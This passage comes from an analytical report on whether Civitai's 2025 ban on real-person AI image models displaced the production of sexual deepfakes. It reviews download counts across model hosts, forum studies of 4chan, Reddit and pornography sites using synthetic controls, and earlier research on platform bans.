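None of these percentages measures displacement, because the labels do not show when a model was copied. A host may have copied a model in 2023 to fill out its catalogue, long before any Civitai ban. Some creators also published on several hosts at once. About 9% of the harmful-use models linked in their descriptions to the same model on another host, and links from Civitai most often went to Tensor.Art. These creators have a backup if one site removes the model, but they have not necessarily left either site.

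### Downloads and audience size

Download counts give a rough idea of how much a copy is used, and a copy matters less if hardly anyone uses it. Harmful-use models averaged 1,549 downloads each on Civitai, 699 on Hugging Face, 172 on SeaArt and fewer than three on Tensor.Art. These averages come mainly from sexual models that don't depict a specific person. If real-person models follow the same pattern, one that moved from Civitai to SeaArt would lose most of its audience. This is some of the better evidence that a copy does not fully replace the original.

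Tensor.Art's download figure almost certainly understates use. Its harmful-use models averaged 30 likes each, ten times their downloads, and people don't usually like a model they have never used. Most users there presumably generate pictures on the site without downloading the file. On average, a model on Civitai had about seven times as many likes as one on Tensor.Art, but more than 500 times as many downloads. SeaArt also offers on-site generation, so its download figure will miss some use too.

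Hawkins and colleagues note that Hugging Face's download figures cover a single month, while Civitai's are lifetime totals. If Wang and colleagues used the standard monthly figure, Hugging Face's 699 downloads would indicate a larger audience than Civitai's 1,549. The 197 real-person models that Hawkins and colleagues sampled on Hugging Face were already getting about 78,000 downloads a month before the ban, which also suggests a larger audience there. But the sample excluded models with fewer than ten downloads a month, and an unadvertised copy in an archivist's account is unlikely to be downloaded as often.

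The main archive site has by far the highest average, at 23,023 downloads per model, or 15 times Civitai's. The archive probably displays numbers inherited from the original hosts, since an index of copies is unlikely to have a bigger audience than the sites it copies from. Its most popular entry, a general model for sexual images with 19 million downloads, is a listing taken from SeaArt and accounts for about a tenth of the archive's total. SeaArt's own average is so low that some of the numbers may include pictures people generated on the site instead of downloads. Either way, the numbers do not show how many people use the archive.

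Some use of these models is not recorded on any of the eight hosts. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful-use models, including 151 real-person models, in the catalogues of two companies that generate images for other people's software. Their customers can run a model without downloading it or visiting the site it came from, and neither company publishes usage figures.

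## Activity on forums after the ban

Two studies of forum posts give better evidence than file and download counts of what people did after Civitai removed its real-person models. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tracked discussion of image-making tools on 4chan and Reddit in the months after the ban. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how many sexual deepfakes people posted or requested on three forums before and after two other events that spring. Both teams favour displacement as an explanation, but neither study was designed to test the effect of Civitai's ban.

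### Talk of tools on 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion devoted to making NCII, and 78,308 from six Reddit communities about sexual AI images. The posts date from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They read only the text and stored no pictures. They labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand and the rest with software, using keywords to detect mentions of "resources" such as LoRAs, base models, prompts and file storage.

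About 12% of the 4chan posts mentioned at least one resource. Monthly mentions rose briefly in July and August, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest "possible displacement" from Civitai.

The main difficulty is that the data start 18 days after the ban, because the archive they came from had nothing earlier. Without figures for the spring, nobody can say whether July and August were unusually busy or a return to normal. The June data also cover only 22 days, so a steady rate of discussion would produce about 40% more mentions in July than in June. This doesn't affect the decline after August, because the data for September and October are complete.

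Even if the rise was real, Civitai's ban on real-person models may not have caused it. Tensor.Art, where many Civitai users had gone, announced its own restrictions on 11 July. LoRAs made up only 28% of all mentions over the whole period, and about a quarter of model mentions were of Grok or Stable Diffusion, general-purpose systems that the ban did not cover.

The keyword count also doesn't distinguish between offers of a LoRA, requests for one and complaints about not finding one. The software labelled 4,975 posts as requests for resources and only 1,241 as sharing them. People who could no longer find a model on Civitai might well have asked for it on 4chan, so some of the summer rise in mentions may reflect scarcity rather than new supply.

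### Signs that models became harder to get

Medeiros and colleagues paraphrase a July 2025 post in which a 4chan user said that members had needed to make new celebrity models privately since Civitai's ban. The user was still looking for models of two particular women. This is a single post, but it links the difficulty directly to the ban, and the monthly totals can't establish that link.

In the study, the guides that members shared led to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, whereas Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 real-person models. Members had other sources, including models they had downloaded before the ban, so 156 is not the whole supply. Still, a newcomer who relied on the guides would have found far fewer models than Civitai had offered in April.

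Casual users who lost access to Civitai could not count on strangers on forums to help them. Only 983 of 26,523 requests (3.7%) received a reply containing a picture or a resource. The true rate is probably higher, since the software missed some posts and some people may have answered without using the reply function.

Some people learned to make the images themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted generated images, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of those had previously interacted with someone who gave instruction. Medeiros and colleagues see these teachers as important in turning onlookers into creators, which is plausible. However, keen members would probably seek out teachers anyway, and the named users may not be typical because more than 95% of posts were anonymous.

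A ban also has less effect in the long run as forum users learn to train models themselves. One poster claimed to have trained models of every girl they knew. A host can't remove a model that its maker never uploads, and few of those women would have had a model on Civitai anyway.

The Reddit posts contain almost no information about Civitai. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 3,683 posts that mentioned commercial "nudification" services, which undress a person in an uploaded photo and need no separate model. Two-thirds of these posts contained referral links, which can earn the person sharing them free credits. In October 2025 the most-mentioned service changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and take back credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. These data do cover the months before the change, and they suggest that a company can quickly reduce the promotion of its own service, though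 some users moved to alternatives.

### MrDeepfakes and the three forums

MrDeepfakes, created in 2018, was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, where users could watch videos and buy and sell custom ones. It closed on 4 or 5 May 2025 and posted a notice that it would not return because a critical service provider had withdrawn, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. The House of Representatives had passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 28 April. The timing led to speculation that the provider was reacting to the bill, but nobody has confirmed this.

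Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single shock. To see what happened elsewhere, they counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's adult request board and on two large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. Website A has a deepfake section that only allows depictions of adults who meet one of several criteria for fame. Website B lets users tag their own posts, including as "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities".

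The researchers used a synthetic control to measure the effect of the shock, because a forum can grow or shrink for many reasons and simply comparing posts before and after April would be misleading. They took other pornographic sections of the same site, which the shock should not have affected, and looked for a weighted mix of them that closely matched the deepfake section before 28 April. They used this mix to estimate what would have happened in the deepfake section without the shock.

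Suppose the average number of weekly posts in two other sections matched the number in the deepfake section all winter. If that average is 1,000 for a week in July and the deepfake section has 1,400 posts, the estimated effect for that week is 400 extra posts.

To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the exercise for each comparison section, as if the shock had hit it instead. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after 28 April by the average before it. If the deepfake section has the largest ratio of the 27 sections, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037. A low p-value means that few unaffected sections departed as strongly from their usual pattern.

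| Forum and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
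| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases on Website A and 4chan are large. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,600 posts a week over the whole study, so an increase of 737 is nearly half its average. The increase on 4chan is about a third of the request board's weekly average, and the increase for AI images on Website B is about a ninth of the average there.

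The 4chan increase is statistically the weakest. With only ten boards to compare, the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the increase significant. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April after what FOX 29's *Is 4chan gone?* described as a major reported hack. The comparison boards went down too, which partly accounts for the outage's effect, but a board where people ask for pictures may recover differently from one where they only post them.

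### Displacement or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure on one part of the deepfake world mainly moved activity to other parts. Their data show that activity rose on the forums they watched, but not that it moved there from elsewhere, because they did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites.

The number of new contributors suggests that migration can't be the whole explanation. Website A gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or about 2,550 over the 23 weeks after the vote. An earlier study had counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes, so even if all of them had moved to Website A, about 670 of the additional contributors would still be unexplained. Some of the 2,550 may have been counted more than once, because the researchers treated anyone who posted after two months of silence as newly active.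 Others may have watched videos on MrDeepfakes without posting there.

Better AI tools could account for much of the growth. A synthetic control works only if, without the vote and the closure, the comparison sections would have followed the same path as the deepfake section. Activity in sections for other kinds of pornography doesn't suddenly rise when someone releases a better image generator. If AI images spread rapidly during 2025 for technical reasons, the method would wrongly count that growth as an effect of the vote and the closure.

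The comparison sections may also have been affected by the law. Users in some of the Website A sections share material from paid platforms, and the Act covers real images as well as fake ones. If a few users stopped posting such material after the House vote, the synthetic control would fall and the gap would look bigger than it was.

Website B's results are even harder to interpret. The only category with a significant rise was "AI-generated", whose pictures need not show a real person. The two categories more closely tied to real people, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users may have started to avoid those labels, but Website B may also just have had more pornography of people who don't exist.

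### Why this does not test Civitai's ban

The study measures image sharing and requests, not the supply of models. A picture on Website A could come from a commercial service, an ordinary photo editor or a LoRA downloaded in 2024. Image posts could therefore rise while the number of available models fell.

Any effect of Civitai's changes also can't be separated from the effects of the law and of MrDeepfakes' closure, because the events came too close together. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April, five days before the House vote, and banned real-person models on 22 May, in the fourth week of the period that the researchers count as "after".

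Website A's rise began before all of these. Posts in its deepfake section diverged from the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, so Civitai's ban in May can't have started the rise. Britain's *Online Safety Act* required sites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March, so the researchers reran the analysis with that date as the starting point. The average gap was about the same, at 763 posts a week, and the statistical break was much sharper. They say they can't tell whether users were anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one or doing something else.

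Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. By contrast, few of Civitai's models depicted private individuals.

Website A is the most relevant of the three because its deepfake section is limited to people with some public profile. If the events of spring 2025 had caused a collapse in celebrity deepfakes, it would probably have appeared there, but none had by September. This is reasonable evidence against a large overall drop in such images on that forum. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from the ban, because posts might have risen even faster if Civitai had kept its models.

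### Later evidence from 4chan

Both studies stopped collecting data before May 2026, when the American removal duty took effect and the FTC (2026) began to enforce it. They also predate several seizures. TechSpot reported in June that the Justice Department had taken over sites that published fake nudes of famous women (*Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized the domain names of 12 sites with videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026). The weak deterrence that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found in 2025 therefore came from a law that authorities had barely begun to use.

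Requests on 4chan continued into 2026. *High risk, small platforms* (Oehmig, 2026) examined 7,616 posts from December 2025 to early March 2026 and found that 38% contained phrases typical of requests or instructions to alter a picture. Oehmig selected the posts using search terms such as "deepfake", so the percentage does not show whether demand was rising or falling.

After 4chan closed its request board in May 2026, interest in AI image tools grew on another of its boards, rising in late June and spiking in early August, according to Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*. This resembles the pattern Medeiros and colleagues saw a year earlier, and the evidence has the same weakness. Open Measures' published figures start on 20 May, after the closure, and the 36,000 posts include many harmless uses of AI. Open Measures attributes only part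 of the increase to people who wanted to make sexual images.

### Research on other bans

Earlier research on bans has produced mixed results, partly because researchers measured different things. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review studies in which bans reduced activity and toxicity on the platform that imposed them, including Chandrasekharan and colleagues' study of Reddit's 2015 ban on hateful communities and Jhaver and colleagues' study of account removals from Twitter. Other researchers looked at where users went next and found that many stayed active on less visible sites, which can happen even when a ban reduces activity on the original platform.

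After Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018, activity moved to MrDeepfakes, which launched a week later and grew into a far larger problem than a single Reddit community.

The closest legal parallel may be FOSTA and SESTA, two American laws against sex trafficking that Congress passed in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating within two weeks. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, while advertisements and visits to offshore sites increased significantly within months. Their study examined the wider market as well as the sites that closed, and a proper test of Civitai's ban would need to do the same.

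Replacements are not always as good as the original, however. 8chan, a message board popular with extremists, closed in 2019 and later returned as 8kun. According to *After 8chan*, from the British security research centre CREST, users complained about technical faults, and several of the old boards never moved because 8kun's administrators had to approve each one. A copied LoRA still works exactly as it did before. But Civitai also had thousands of people making new models, and an archive of old files can't supply models of people who have become famous since.
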